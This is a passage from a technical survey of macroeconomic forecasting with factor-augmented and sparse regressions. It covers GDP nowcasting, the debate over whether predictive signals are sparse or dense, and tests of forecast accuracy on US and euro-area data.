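*Factor-augmented sparse MIDAS regressions with an application to nowcasting* (Beyhum and Striaukas, 2024) combines all these elements to nowcast US GDP growth, which means estimating the current quarter's figure before the statistical agency publishes it. The target was the first official estimate. The predictors were four lags of GDP growth, 76 monthly FRED-MD series and 36 weekly financial series. At the end of a quarter, the model used the last six months of the monthly series and the last 26 weeks of the weekly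 ones, which makes 1,392 values. The first regression had fewer than 100 quarters of data.

They approximated the lag coefficients of each series with four polynomials, which reduced the lags to 448 weighted sums. Most of the reduction came from the weekly series. For nowcasts two months before the end of the quarter, they used only four values of each monthly series, so the four polynomials did not reduce the number of coefficients for those series. They extracted factors from the monthly weighted sums, left the factors' coefficients unpenalised, and estimated everything else with the sparse-group lasso.

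The next table compares this combined model with a factor model and with a sparse-group lasso without factors. It shows each model's mean squared error relative to that of an autoregression with four lags, calculated from the root mean squared errors.

| Period and model | 2 months before quarter's end | 1 month before | At quarter's end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2008 to mid-2022, factors only | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
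| 2008 to mid-2022, sparse only | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 2008 to mid-2022, combined | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 2008 to 2019, factors only | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| 2008 to 2019, sparse only | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| 2008 to 2019, combined | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

Over the whole period, the combined model's end-of-quarter error was about a fifth of either alternative's. But the ten quarters from 2020 onward account for about 97 percent of the autoregression's total squared error, so these figures mostly reflect the pandemic. GDP collapsed in the second quarter of 2020 and rebounded in the third. The sparse model underestimated both movements, the factor model was erratic, and the combined model came close to both. Before 2020, adding factors to the sparse model made little difference and slightly worsened two of the three nowcasts, but adding individual series to the factors helped in both periods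 at nearly every stage of the quarter.

Beyhum and Striaukas report that the combined model's advantage over the full period is statistically significant at the 5 percent level, but they advise caution because nobody has validated the test for these methods. The test result is also weak evidence because so much of the advantage depends on two or three quarters.

They also replaced the estimated factors with published indexes of economic activity. The Chicago Fed's National Activity Index and the Aruoba–Diebold–Scotti business conditions index both gave slightly better nowcasts than the estimated factors before 2020. Over the full period, using the Chicago index reduced the relative error two months before the end of the quarter from 0.34 to 0.11, although the estimated factors were better later in the quarter. A forecaster may therefore get most of the benefit without extracting new factors.

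In a second application, they predicted whether the economy was in recession. They measured accuracy by the chance that a randomly chosen recession quarter gets a higher predicted probability of recession than a randomly chosen non-recession quarter. At the end of the quarter, this chance was 0.74 with factors only, 0.96 with the sparse model and 0.98 with the combined model. Two months earlier, the figures were 0.71, 0.86 and 0.91. The period contained only two recessions, in 2008–09 and 2020.

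Their simulations give a cleaner comparison, but they favour the combined model because the target depended on both a factor and a few individual series. With 50 periods of data and normally distributed errors, the mean squared error was 1.50 for the factor model, 1.38 for the sparse model and 1.18 for the combined model. With 200 periods, these fell to 1.40, 0.94 and 0.61. More data helped the factor model least because it could not use the individual series.

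### Using data from other countries or periods

Macroeconomic samples are short for estimating hundreds of coefficients, even with a penalty. One way to get more data is to pool units, such as countries or companies, that share the same coefficients. *Factor-Augmented Machine Learning Panel Regressions* (Babii, Barbaglia and colleagues, 2026) extends Beyhum and Striaukas's method to this case. Factors are especially useful here because a common shock, such as a jump in oil prices, affects many units at once. Without factors, the shock would end up in the regression's errors and make them correlated across units.

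Their main result is a bound on the average squared error of the fitted predictions, relative to the true regression. Ignoring constants, it is

{g[1 + ln(G/g)] + c[1 + ln(D/c)]}/n

where n is the number of units times the number of periods, G is the number of candidate variables, g is the number that matter and c is the number of nonzero coefficients. D is the total number of coefficients in the g largest groups. The first term is the cost of finding the right variables, and the second is the cost of finding the right coefficients within them.

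Suppose there are 128 variables with four coefficients each, and five of the variables matter. If all 20 of their coefficients are nonzero, the expression in braces is 41, compared with 65 for the best rate the ordinary lasso can achieve. If each of the five has only one nonzero coefficient, the expression is 33, compared with 23 for the lasso. The group structure helps when the useful coefficients are clustered in a few variables, but not when they are scattered.

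The paper is theoretical and includes no simulations or data. Its convergence rate holds only if the errors that remain after accounting for the factors are independent, which rules out overlapping targets.

Another option is to borrow from data that are similar but not identical. Fu and Jiang (2025), in *Transfer learning for high-dimensional Factor-augmented sparse linear model*, extend Fan, Lou and Yu's model in this way. They start with a small main data set and several others, called sources:

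1. Estimate the factors separately in each data set, and remove them from the predictors and the target.
2. Pool the main data set with the useful sources, and estimate a single set of lasso coefficients.
3. Using only the main data set, estimate a correction to these coefficients, with another lasso penalty so that most of the corrections are zero.

To decide which sources are useful, the method divides the main data set into three parts. It fits the model to two parts plus one source, tests the model on the third part, and repeats this with each part left out in turn. The source is kept unless the model predicts much worse than a lasso fitted to the main data set alone.

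Fu and Jiang simulated data with 500 predictors, 20 of them useful, and 300 observations in the main data set and in each of ten source data sets. The coefficient estimates became more accurate as more of the sources resembled the main data set, but pooling all ten regardless of similarity worked poorly. In a separate simulation with 200 observations in the main data set, 95 percent confidence intervals for a group of coefficients covered the true values only 64 to 76 percent of the time without the sources, and 94 to 96 percent of the time with them.

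They then repeated Fan, Lou and Yu's FRED-MD exercise, with each 90-month window as the main data set and the remaining months as two sources. The table shows the out-of-sample R²:

| Target and period | Lasso | Lasso with transfer | Combined model | Combined model with transfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Housing starts, 1992–2007 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Treasury yield, 1992–2007 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
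| Housing starts, 2010–2020 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Treasury yield, 2010–2020 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

Transfer improved both methods in every case, but no forecaster could have obtained these results at the time, because the predictors again come from the same month as the target and the sources include later data. The predictions for 1992–2007 use data from 2010 to 2020.

The two studies also report different results for the methods they share. For the Treasury yield in 2010–2020, Fan, Lou and Yu's lasso had an R² of 0.54, below the combined model's 0.66, while Fu and Jiang's lasso had an R² of 0.75, above the combined model's 0.67. The studies used the same database, periods and window length, so details such as data cleaning and the choice of penalty can matter as much as whether the model includes factors.

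## Whether the predictive signal is sparse or spread out

A forecaster with hundreds of predictors and a few hundred months of data has to restrict the coefficients, because estimating them all freely adds too much error. This would be true in any economy. The lasso also assumes that only a few predictors matter, which is a claim about the economy and may be false.

Factor regression restricts the coefficients without assuming that only a few series matter. A forecast of 0.3f(t) requires only one estimated coefficient, but the factor f(t) is a weighted sum of the whole panel, so every series affects the forecast. The model is therefore dense in the original series, meaning that many of them have small nonzero coefficients. Ridge regression is also dense, while the lasso gives a sparse model, with most coefficients equal to zero.

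Suppose 100 predictors, uncorrelated with each other in a sample of 463 rows, together explain 30 percent of the target's variance. The table shows how much each method's squared error exceeds that of the best possible forecast, as a share of the predictable variance. Ridge and the lasso use the best penalty for each case.

| Method | One predictor matters | All 100 matter equally |
| --- | --- | --- |
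| Least squares | 50% | 50% |
| Ridge | 34% | 34% |
| Lasso | 3% | 45% |

Ridge does equally well in both cases, whereas the lasso's accuracy depends heavily on which one is true.

### A prior that allows both

Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, use the data to assess whether a sparse or a dense model is more plausible. They point out that if a method can only keep or drop predictors, dropping them is its only way to limit estimation error, so it may select a small model even when many predictors matter. Their method treats the number of predictors and the amount of shrinkage separately.

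The method is Bayesian, so it updates a prior distribution for the coefficients with the data to get a posterior distribution. Its spike-and-slab prior sets each coefficient to zero with probability 1 − q and otherwise draws it from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ²γ², where σ² is the error variance. A low q means a sparse model, and a low γ means strong shrinkage. Setting q to 1 gives ridge regression.

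Both q and γ are unknown. All values of q are equally likely beforehand, and so are all values of

R² = qNγ²/(1 + qNγ²)

which is roughly the share of the target's variance that the N predictors explain. For a given R², including more predictors means making each coefficient smaller. With 130 predictors and an R² of 0.25, a typical coefficient is 0.26σ if 5 predictors matter, 0.11σ if 30 do and 0.05σ if all of them do.

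Giannone and colleagues applied the method to six well-known data sets:

| Target | Candidate predictors | Observations | Most likely q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly growth of US industrial production | 130 | 659 | About 0.23 |
| Economic growth across countries, 1960–1985 | 60 | 90 | 1 |
| Annual US share returns above the Treasury bill rate | 16 | 68 | 1, but almost any value is plausible |
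| Monthly returns on individual US shares | 144 | About 1.4 million | Between 0 and 1 |
| Murder rates in US states | 284 | 576 | Close to 0 |
| US court rulings on government takings of property | 138 | 312 | Close to 1 |

Only the murder data clearly favoured a sparse model. The industrial production data are the most relevant to factor regressions because they come from FRED-MD, and their result was intermediate. A q of 0.23 corresponds to about 30 of the 130 predictors. But the posterior was not concentrated on a particular 30, which would have left the other 100 with inclusion probabilities near zero. No predictor was systematically excluded. Giannone and colleagues suggest that this is partly because many of the series carry similar information.

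Small coefficients would make the useful predictors hard to identify even if the series were uncorrelated. If 30 predictors matter and together explain a quarter of the target's variance, half of their coefficients will be smaller than about 0.07σ, which is less than two standard errors with 659 months of data.

When Giannone and colleagues looked only at low values of q, a few predictors stood out more clearly, so a researcher who assumes sparsity will tend to find it. Small models also forecast less accurately in every data set except the murder data, and choosing a single small model was usually worse than averaging over many.

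They tested the method on simulated data with 100 predictors and 200 observations, where 5, 10 or all 100 predictors mattered. It generally recovered the right proportion when the predictors explained 25 or 50 percent of the target's variance, but tended to find too few when they explained 5 percent. A standard lasso greatly overstated sparsity when all 100 mattered. The method can understate sparsity if a few useful predictors are highly correlated with a large set of useless ones, because a combination of the useless ones can then substitute for the useful ones.

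### Does the answer depend on the prior?

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, Fava and Lopes (2020) reply that the prior used in the study subtitled "The Illusion of Sparsity" may itself favour dense models. Including a predictor with a coefficient near zero is almost the same as leaving it out, so the two models fit the data almost equally well, and a predictor with almost no effect can have a high inclusion probability. In the cross-country growth data, one predictor was included 62 percent of the time, but its coefficient was as likely to be negative as positive.

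They then added two series of random numbers to each of five data sets. The method included the random series 12 and 21 percent of the time in the industrial production data. It included them 56 and 55 percent of the time in the cross-country data, but only four of the other 60 predictors had lower rates. They tried only one pair of random series per data set, so the percentages depend partly on chance.

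The figures for industrial production are roughly what the prior should produce. If we again assume that 30 of 130 uncorrelated predictors explain a quarter of the variance, a useless predictor whose estimate is one standard error from zero has an inclusion probability of about 14 percent. An estimate three standard errors from zero would raise this to about 85 percent. The method therefore did not greatly overstate the usefulness of the random series. But their inclusion rates were not far below 23 percent, so a typical series in the panel may look only slightly more useful than noise.

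In the most important experiment, Fava and Lopes replaced the normal prior with a Student-t prior, which makes large coefficients more likely. With the heaviest tails they tried, only 7 of the 130 predictors of industrial production had an inclusion probability above one half, few enough that an economist could reasonably call the model sparse. In the cross-country data, the same change lowered the inclusion probabilities but left the ranking of the main predictors largely unchanged.

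Fava and Lopes say their results do not contradict the original conclusion that economists should not assume sparsity without evidence. But the results weaken the estimate of about 30 useful predictors, since another reasonable prior gives a lower estimate.

Shen and Xiu (2025), in *Can Machines Learn Weak Signals?*, offer a different explanation for the lasso's difficulties. They show that when signals are weak enough, ridge can still forecast better than predicting zero, but the lasso cannot. From six economic data sets, they conclude that the lasso's main problem may be weak signals, and not necessarily a lack of sparsity. A poor lasso forecast is therefore not good evidence that many predictors matter, because there may be only a few, with coefficients too small for the lasso to find.

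### Sparse in which variables?

Whether a model is sparse also depends on how the forecaster defines the predictors. If only the first principal component matters, the model has one nonzero coefficient on the components but many on the original series. Giannone and colleagues acknowledge this, and their results are about the original series.

The same problem arises with just two series. Let x₁ and x₂ be uncorrelated and have unit variance. The forecaster could instead use their sum and the gap between them, each divided by √2 to keep the variance at 1:

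s = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and g = (x₁ − x₂)/√2

Least squares gives the same forecast whether the predictors are x₁ and x₂ or s and g, but the lasso does not. Suppose the least-squares forecast is 0.12x₁ − 0.12x₂, which equals 0.17g. With a threshold of 0.10, the lasso on x₁ and x₂ shrinks this forecast to 0.02x₁ − 0.02x₂. The lasso on s and g shrinks it to 0.07g, or about 0.05x₁ − 0.05x₂, which is about two and a half times as large.

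| Least-squares forecast | Lasso using x₁ and x₂ | Lasso using s and g |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.12x₁ − 0.12x₂ | 0.02x₁ − 0.02x₂ | 0.05x₁ − 0.05x₂ |
| 0.12x₁ | 0.02x₁ | 0 |

In the second row, only x₁ matters. Its effect is now split between s and g, with a coefficient of 0.085 on each, so the lasso drops both. Neither choice of variables is better in general.

Forecasters often make such choices. For example, a panel can contain a long-term and a short-term interest rate, or one of them and the spread between the two. Ridge gives the same forecast with x₁ and x₂ as with s and g because switching between these pairs is a rotation. Replacing a long rate with a spread is not a rotation, so it would affect ridge and principal components too.

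In *The Fragility of Sparsity*, Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard (2023) revisited three studies that used the lasso or similar methods to choose control variables. They changed details that do not affect least squares, such as which category of a variable serves as the baseline. In a study of how wartime deaths among white soldiers affected Black workers' access to semi-skilled jobs, the estimated effect ranged from 0.24 to 0.66 depending on these details, with standard errors of about 0.13 to 0.15. The least-squares estimate was 0.12 throughout.

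If a researcher randomly rotates the p predictors of a model with one nonzero coefficient, the probability that the new model is even approximately sparse is of order p^(−p/4). For 50 predictors, that is less than 1 in 10²¹. Researchers don't choose variables this way, but the result means that they need a reason to expect sparsity in the particular variables they use.

Kolesár and colleagues then tested for sparsity directly. If only a few predictors matter, the lasso's residuals should be only slightly larger than those from least squares, and the two methods should give similar estimates of the effect of interest. For six of the seven outcomes in the three studies, at least one test rejected sparsity. The tests require fewer predictors than observations, so they could not be used with six monthly values of every FRED-MD series as predictors.

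They advise using least squares unless the number of predictors is close to the number of observations. This makes sense for estimating one effect, but not for forecasting. With one predictor for every five observations, assuming sparsity typically reduces the standard error of a single effect by at most about 11 percent. A forecast uses all the coefficients, and estimating that many by least squares adds about 25 percent of σ² to its expected squared error.

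### Is anything sparse left after the factors?

Factors and individual series can both matter, so the evidence for dense models does not rule out a few useful series on top of the factors. Beyhum and Striaukas (2023), in *Testing for sparse idiosyncratic components in factor-augmented regression models*, test for this possibility. Their null hypothesis is that only the factors matter. The test has four steps:

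1. Estimate the factors, and remove their effects from the target and from every series in the panel.
2. Calculate the covariance between what remains of the target and what remains of each series. The largest of these in absolute value, multiplied by 2, is the test statistic.
3. Fit a lasso to the remainders, multiply its residuals by random normal draws, and recalculate the largest covariance. Repeat this many times to find how large the statistic could be by chance.
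4. Reject the null hypothesis if the actual statistic exceeds the chosen percentile of the simulated ones.

The comparison has to allow for the number of series. With 120 independent series and 480 months, chance alone would produce at least one correlation above about 0.16 in 5 percent of samples. A series with that correlation explains 2.6 percent of what the factors leave unexplained, but a series needs to explain only about 0.2 percent to improve the forecast, so the test can miss useful series.

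The test is also much better at finding one strong effect than many weak ones. In simulations with 200 series and 200 periods, it rejected the null hypothesis 97 percent of the time when one idiosyncratic component had a coefficient of 0.3. When the same signal was spread evenly over all 200 series, it rejected the null only 7 percent of the time, close to the 5 percent expected by chance.

Beyhum and Striaukas applied the test to one-month-ahead regressions for the series in FRED-MD, using data from 1980 to 2019. The table shows the number of series in each category for which the test rejected the factor-only model at the 5 percent level.

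| Category | Series | Rejections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output and income | 16 | 7 |
| Consumption, orders and inventories | 9 | 7 |
| Labour market | 31 | 21 |
| Housing | 10 | 0 |
| Money and credit | 12 | 2 |
| Stock market | 3 | 0 |
| Interest and exchange rates | 19 | 14 |
| Prices | 20 | 13 |

The test rejected the factor-only model for 64 of the 120 series. But these regressions leave out the target's own current and past values, which forecasters normally include. Manufacturing output, for example, might help predict total industrial production only because it resembles the latest value of total production. This could explain many rejections for prices, where the target's own past values matter most. The test also rejects too often if the forecaster uses too few factors, so some rejections may come from a missing factor.

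The housing result differs from that of Fan, Lou and Yu, whose same-month tests rejected the factor-only model for housing starts in the Northeast. Other housing series may help explain this month's starts without helping to predict next month's.

*Adaptive adequacy testing of high-dimensional factor-augmented regression model* (2025) adds a test that combines evidence across all the series, which is better suited to many small effects. It compares four tests on FRED-MD. For 1992–2007, all four rejected the factor-only model for the number of people unemployed for 5 to 14 weeks and for unfilled orders for durable goods. For 2010–2020, all four rejected it for real consumer spending and for employment in trade, transport and utilities.

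A statistically significant remainder does not guarantee a better forecast. In *Factor-Driven Network Informed Restricted Vector Autoregression*, the lasso added nothing to the factors, while an estimated network lowered the mean squared error for industrial production by only about 4 percent, from 0.0077 to 0.0074. The paper reports no significance test for this difference, which is measured over 240 monthly forecasts.

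The network model sorts the series into groups whose idiosyncratic components move together, then lets each series depend on last month's values of every series in its own group and of none outside it. The lasso, which looks for a few useful series, can struggle with this pattern because the signal is spread over many related series. In simulated data with such groups, the squared error was 1.87 for the network model and 1.91 for factors alone. Adding the lasso to the factors raised the error to 1.95, even though the idiosyncratic components were predictable.

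The paper suggests that the groups may reflect weak factors. In another simulation, where the data contained only ordinary factors, the network model improved forecasts when the forecaster used too few of them. The 4 percent gain for industrial production may therefore come from small factors that principal components missed, rather than from a few individually important series.

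## How accurate these forecasts have been

Most studies compare a factor regression with an autoregression, which is the same model with all the factor coefficients set to zero. Because one model contains the other, it is hard to tell a real gain in accuracy from luck.

### Why the usual test fails

The standard test of equal accuracy, which Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed in 1995, divides the average monthly difference between two models' squared errors by its standard error. If two unrelated models are equally accurate, the result roughly follows a standard normal distribution, so a value above 1.64 is significant at the 5 percent level.

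With nested models, useless factors get coefficients close to zero in a long sample, so the two forecasts converge. The average difference in their accuracy and its standard error shrink toward zero, and the ratio of the two, which is the test statistic, does not approach a normal distribution. Estimating the useless coefficients also makes the larger model's forecasts slightly worse. If a forecaster estimates the coefficients of k useless, uncorrelated factors once, from R months, and then forecasts the next n months, the test statistic centres on roughly −½√(kn/R) instead of zero. With eight factors and R equal to n, that is −1.4, and the test finds a significant gain about 0.2 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. It will therefore also miss many real gains.

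Todd Clark and Michael McCracken worked out the correct distribution in 2001, and later work showed that it still holds when the factors are estimated. But the critical values depend on how the researcher divides the sample between estimation and testing, and they have to be simulated. *New Tests of Equal Forecast Accuracy for Factor-Augmented Regressions with Weaker Loadings* (Margaritella and Stauskas, 2024) calls this solution elegant but impractical.

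### Averaging over different months

They instead use tests by Jean-Yves Pitarakis, which average the two models' errors over different parts of the test period. With 400 test months, for example, the autoregression's average might cover all 400 and the factor regression's only the first 260. Even if the factors are useless, the two averages differ by chance because they cover different months. The standard error of this difference does not shrink to zero too quickly, so the usual normal critical values apply.

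The drawback is that the test has less power. If the errors are normal with a variance of 1, the standard error in this example is 0.052, so the factor regression's average squared error has to be about 8.5 percent lower for the improvement to be significant. Adding the average squared gap between the two forecasts to the measured gain recovers some of the lost power, because it roughly offsets the noise from estimating the extra coefficients.

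Another test, for encompassing, checks whether mixing some of the factor forecast into the autoregression's forecast reduces the error. It cannot if the autoregression already contains all the useful information. This test uses all the test months but weights some more heavily than others, and its standard error in the same example is only 0.014.

Margaritella and Stauskas prove that these tests remain valid with estimated factors, provided each factor's strength, α, exceeds ½. This condition is stricter than the one for estimating factors over a single sample, because the forecaster re-estimates the factors every month and their rotation keeps changing.

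A significant result means that the factors' true coefficients are probably not all zero, not that the estimated regression forecasts better.

### Results for the United States

Margaritella and Stauskas applied four of these tests to one-month-ahead forecasts of 14 FRED-MD series, using 117 series from 1960 to 2024. They compared a one-lag autoregression with the same model plus an average of about seven factors. At least one test was significant at the 5 percent level for every target except real consumer spending.

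That count is generous, because with four tests a target has up to four chances to produce a significant result by luck. The researchers recommend relying on a result only if the encompassing test and at least one other are significant. Nine targets meet this standard, including industrial production, employment, unemployment, housing starts and consumer prices.

The tests also disagree in a systematic way. The table shows p-values for three targets, where a value below 0.05 favours the factors.

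| Test | Months for the autoregression | Months for the factor regression | Industrial production | Consumer prices | 10-year Treasury yield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encompassing | All | All, with extra weight on the first 40% | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.999 |
| Accuracy 1 | All | First 65% | 0.000 | 0.029 | 0.963 |
| Accuracy 2 | First 80% to 100%, averaged | First 60% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.985 |
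| Accuracy 3 | First 60% | First 80% to 100%, averaged | 0.919 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

A change in the size of economic shocks could produce this pattern even if the factors were useless. Suppose both models make identical forecasts, and their squared errors average 1 in the first 65 percent of the 400 test months and 1.5 in the rest. The first accuracy test would compare 1.175 for the autoregression with 1 for the factor regression, a difference of about 2.8 standard errors. The encompassing statistic would be about 1.7, which is barely significant. The third accuracy test would have the opposite sign, as it does for industrial production and consumer prices. If the shocks became smaller over time, all the signs would reverse, as they do for the Treasury yield.

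The proofs allow volatility to fluctuate but assume that its long-run average stays constant. That assumption is doubtful for a sample from 1960 to 2024, so the p-values are weaker evidence than they appear.

Margaritella and Stauskas also tested whether factors extracted from inflation in 23 countries help forecast each country's inflation one quarter ahead. The results for eight countries, including the United States, France and Spain, meet their recommended standard. None of the four tests gives a significant result for Germany or Italy.

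### Results for the euro area

Morico and Stauskas (2025), in *Robust Tests for Factor-Augmented Regressions*, apply similar tests to European data but replace principal components with simple averages. They sort 118 euro-area series into 11 groups, such as prices and interest rates, and use each group's average as a factor. The tests then remain valid even if the true number of factors is unknown, as long as there are at least as many groups as factors and the averages capture all the factors.

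The table applies the same standard, which requires an encompassing test and at least one other test to be significant at the 5 percent level. The forecasts are for one quarter ahead and use data transformed to be stationary.

| Target | Euro area | Germany | France | Italy | Spain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wages and salaries | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
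| Unemployment | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Consumer prices excluding food and energy | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Industrial production | No | No | No | No | No |
| Long-term interest rate | No | No | No | No | No |
| Share prices | No | No | No | No | No |

Some of these successes may be false positives. The data start in 2000, which gives roughly 100 quarters. Morico and Stauskas simulated 100 periods with ten series per group, using the same test setting as here, and useless factors came out significant in the encompassing test 19 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. The pandemic also falls late in the sample, so a change in volatility is again a concern, although they screened the data for outliers.

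### A few factors or many components

Even if factors help, a few of them may not contain all the useful information in the panel. Stock and Watson tested this in *Generalized Shrinkage Methods for Forecasting Using Many Predictors* (2012) by comparing a regression on the first five principal components with methods that could use the first fifty.

They show that several of these methods are approximately the same calculation. Each estimates the coefficients by least squares and multiplies each one by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on its t-statistic:

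forecast = Σᵢ ψ(tᵢ) δ̂ᵢ Pᵢ

Here Pᵢ is the latest value of component i, δ̂ᵢ is its least-squares coefficient, tᵢ is the t-statistic and ψ is the shrinkage function. Pretesting sets ψ to 1 if the t-statistic exceeds a threshold in absolute value and to 0 otherwise. Bagging repeats the pretest on many artificial samples and averages the results, which smooths the jump between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 2, pretesting drops a component with a t-statistic of 1.9 and fully keeps one with 2.1, while bagging keeps 67 percent of the first coefficient and 73 percent of the second. Bayesian model averaging also makes ψ a smooth curve, and Stock and Watson added a flexible logit curve. The five-factor regression sets ψ to 1 for the first five components and 0 for the others, whatever their t-statistics.

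They forecast 143 quarterly US series from 1985 to 2008, using a rolling window of 100 quarters. The table shows the median ratio of each method's mean squared error to that of the five-factor regression, so values above 1 mean the five-factor regression was more accurate. Each entry is the square of the published ratio of root mean squared errors.

| Method | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 4 quarters |
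| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autoregression with four lags | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Least squares on 50 components | 1.23 | 1.18 | 1.14 |
| Pretesting | 1.10 | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| Bagging | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Bayesian model averaging | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Logit | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

No shrinkage method beat the five factors for the typical series at any horizon. This test slightly understates shrinkage's accuracy, because the shrinkage function is difficult to estimate from only 100 quarters. Cross-validation on the whole sample from 1960 put shrinkage slightly ahead, but it leaves out the accuracy lost in estimating that function. Stock and Watson conclude that the two approaches are about equally accurate.

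The methods tied in accuracy but work very differently. In full-sample estimates with 100 components, Bayesian model averaging put at least 90 percent of its weight on the first five components for about a quarter of the series. For another quarter, it put only about 5 percent on them, as equal weighting would.

The results also varied by type of series. The next table again shows median squared errors relative to those of the five-factor forecast, for forecasts one quarter ahead.

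| Category | Autoregression | Bayesian model averaging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unemployment rates | 1.30 | 0.99 |
| GDP components | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| Industrial production | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Employment | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| Inventories | 1.04 | 0.85 |
| Prices | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Share prices | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Exchange rates | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Housing | 0.95 | 0.93 |

Factors improved forecasts of unemployment the most. Neither factors nor shrinkage improved forecasts of prices, shares or exchange rates. Inventories were the main exception to the general result, but that category has only six series.

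### Individual series and nonlinear methods

Stock and Watson compared only linear forecasts built from principal components. Other methods do relatively better in studies that let them use the individual series or allow nonlinear relationships.

In a 2014 comparison of forecasts for 11 US series, Hyun Hak Kim and Norman Swanson found that plain factor models, model averaging, and combinations of factors with shrinkage were each the most accurate about a third of the time. The combinations did best in recessions, and model averaging did better in expansions. Stephan Smeekes and Etienne Wijler reported in 2018 that penalised regressions such as the lasso were competitive with factor models on US data. In their simulations, these regressions were also more robust to misspecification, even when the data had a factor structure.

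Wang, Zhu and Yu forecast employment and consumer prices more accurately by selecting predictors from 768 current and lagged values than by using their factor regression. This does not contradict Stock and Watson's result, because each principal component combines all the series in the panel, so adding a twentieth component does not easily recover a signal specific to one series.

In 2021, Marcelo Medeiros and co-authors found that a random forest, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees, predicted US inflation more accurately than linear methods, including factor models. They attributed this partly to nonlinear relationships. *How Is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?*, by Philippe Goulet Coulombe and co-authors, helps explain this result. It varies one feature of the forecasting method at a time and finds that nonlinearity brings the largest gains, while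 factors remain the best way to compress the panel. Forecasters can therefore use factors as inputs to a nonlinear method.

### Why the early gains were larger

In Stock and Watson's 2002 test, factor regressions reduced the squared error for 12-month industrial production growth by about 40 percent. In their 2012 test, forecasts using five factors beat the autoregression for 85 of the 143 series at one quarter ahead, but for only 59 at two quarters and 53 at four. For the typical industrial production series, the factor forecast was 2 percent worse than the autoregression at two quarters ahead.

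The test period is a more likely cause of the difference than the type of data or the forecast target, neither of which can explain it, because both tests used revised data and forecast average growth over the whole horizon. The 2002 test began in 1970 and included the deep recessions of the 1970s and early 1980s. The 2012 test began in 1985, during the Great Moderation, a period of unusually steady growth and inflation. When Stock and Watson used cross-validation to extend their comparison back to 1960, the five factors beat the autoregression for more than three-quarters of the series at one quarter ahead, compared with about half for 1985 to 2008.

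### Forecasting with the data of the time

Methods that rely on recent figures look more accurate when tested on revised data than they would have been in real time. In *MACROCAST*, Carriero and colleagues avoid this by using the version of FRED-MD available in each month from August 1999 to December 2024. They measure errors against the figures published about six months after the month being forecast, which include the early revisions but not later redefinitions. They leave out forecasts for January to June 2020.

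The table gives the mean squared error of their direct factor regression relative to that of a one-lag autoregression, again calculated from the published root mean squared errors.

| Target | 1 month | 3 months | 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employment | 0.76 | 0.83 | 1.04 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.88 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Industrial production | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| Capacity utilisation in manufacturing | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
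| Federal funds rate | 2.48 | 1.28 | 1.08 |
| Median of 123 series | 0.96 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

Factors improved forecasts of employment and unemployment a few months ahead and of industrial production one month ahead. They did not improve forecasts of any of these targets 12 months ahead.

Part of the contrast with Stock and Watson's early results arises because the forecast targets differ. Carriero and colleagues forecast the transformed series in a single month, such as growth in the twelfth month ahead, whereas Stock and Watson forecast average growth over all twelve. Suppose monthly growth is the sum of a slow component that stays constant all year and has a variance of 1, and independent monthly noise with a variance of 4. A forecaster who knew the slow component exactly could explain 20 percent of the variance of growth in one month, but 75 percent of the variance of average growth over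 twelve. Ratios for single months will therefore stay closer to 1 even if the factors are equally informative.

Factor forecasts of the federal funds rate were much less accurate than the autoregression's, with a squared error two and a half times as large. Groen and Kapetanios had also found that factors made one-month forecasts of this rate worse after 1985. The Federal Reserve held the rate near zero for years at a time, so a forecast of almost no change was hard to beat. Coefficients estimated partly on more volatile decades would tend to predict changes that did not happen.

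### Breaks, the pandemic and the 2021 inflation

A factor regression assumes that the series keep responding to the factors in the same way. Morico and Stauskas tested this on the euro-area data and found breaks in the loadings in the first quarter of 2009 and the second quarter of 2020. The estimated number of factors rose from one before the first break to two between the breaks and three after the second.

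One factor with a break in its loadings looks like two factors with constant loadings. If a series has a loading of λ on factor f before the break and μ after it, its common component is λf₁ + μf₂, where f₁ equals f before the break and zero afterwards, and f₂ is the reverse. Including extra factors can absorb the change in loadings, but it does not correct the forecasting coefficients if those have also changed.

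The 2021 rise in US inflation was a different problem because it came after the estimation sample had ended. Consumer prices rose at an average annual rate of 6.93 percent that year. According to Stevanović, the Survey of Professional Forecasters averaged 3.89 percent over its four 2021 rounds, and the Congressional Budget Office's two projections averaged 2.65 percent. Both could take rising inflation into account as the year went on. Econometric and machine-learning models also predicted moderate inflation.

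Stevanović blames the estimation sample more than the form of the models. Decades of stable inflation dominated the data, so the 1970s had little influence on the estimates. A simple univariate model estimated on the full sample up to December 2020 predicted inflation of about 3.5 percent. Adding the same kind of model's average errors from 1978–79 raised the forecast to 6.83 percent, and re-estimating the model on 1973–80 alone also brought the forecast much closer to actual inflation.

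He argues that a forecaster could have seen the resemblance to the 1970s by December 2020, from supply-chain pressure, rising commodity prices and loose monetary policy. But he chose the comparison knowing what happened next. The corrections also worked for eight other price indexes, but these went through the same surge, so they provide little evidence of how often a similar warning would have been a false alarm.

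### Pretrained time-series models

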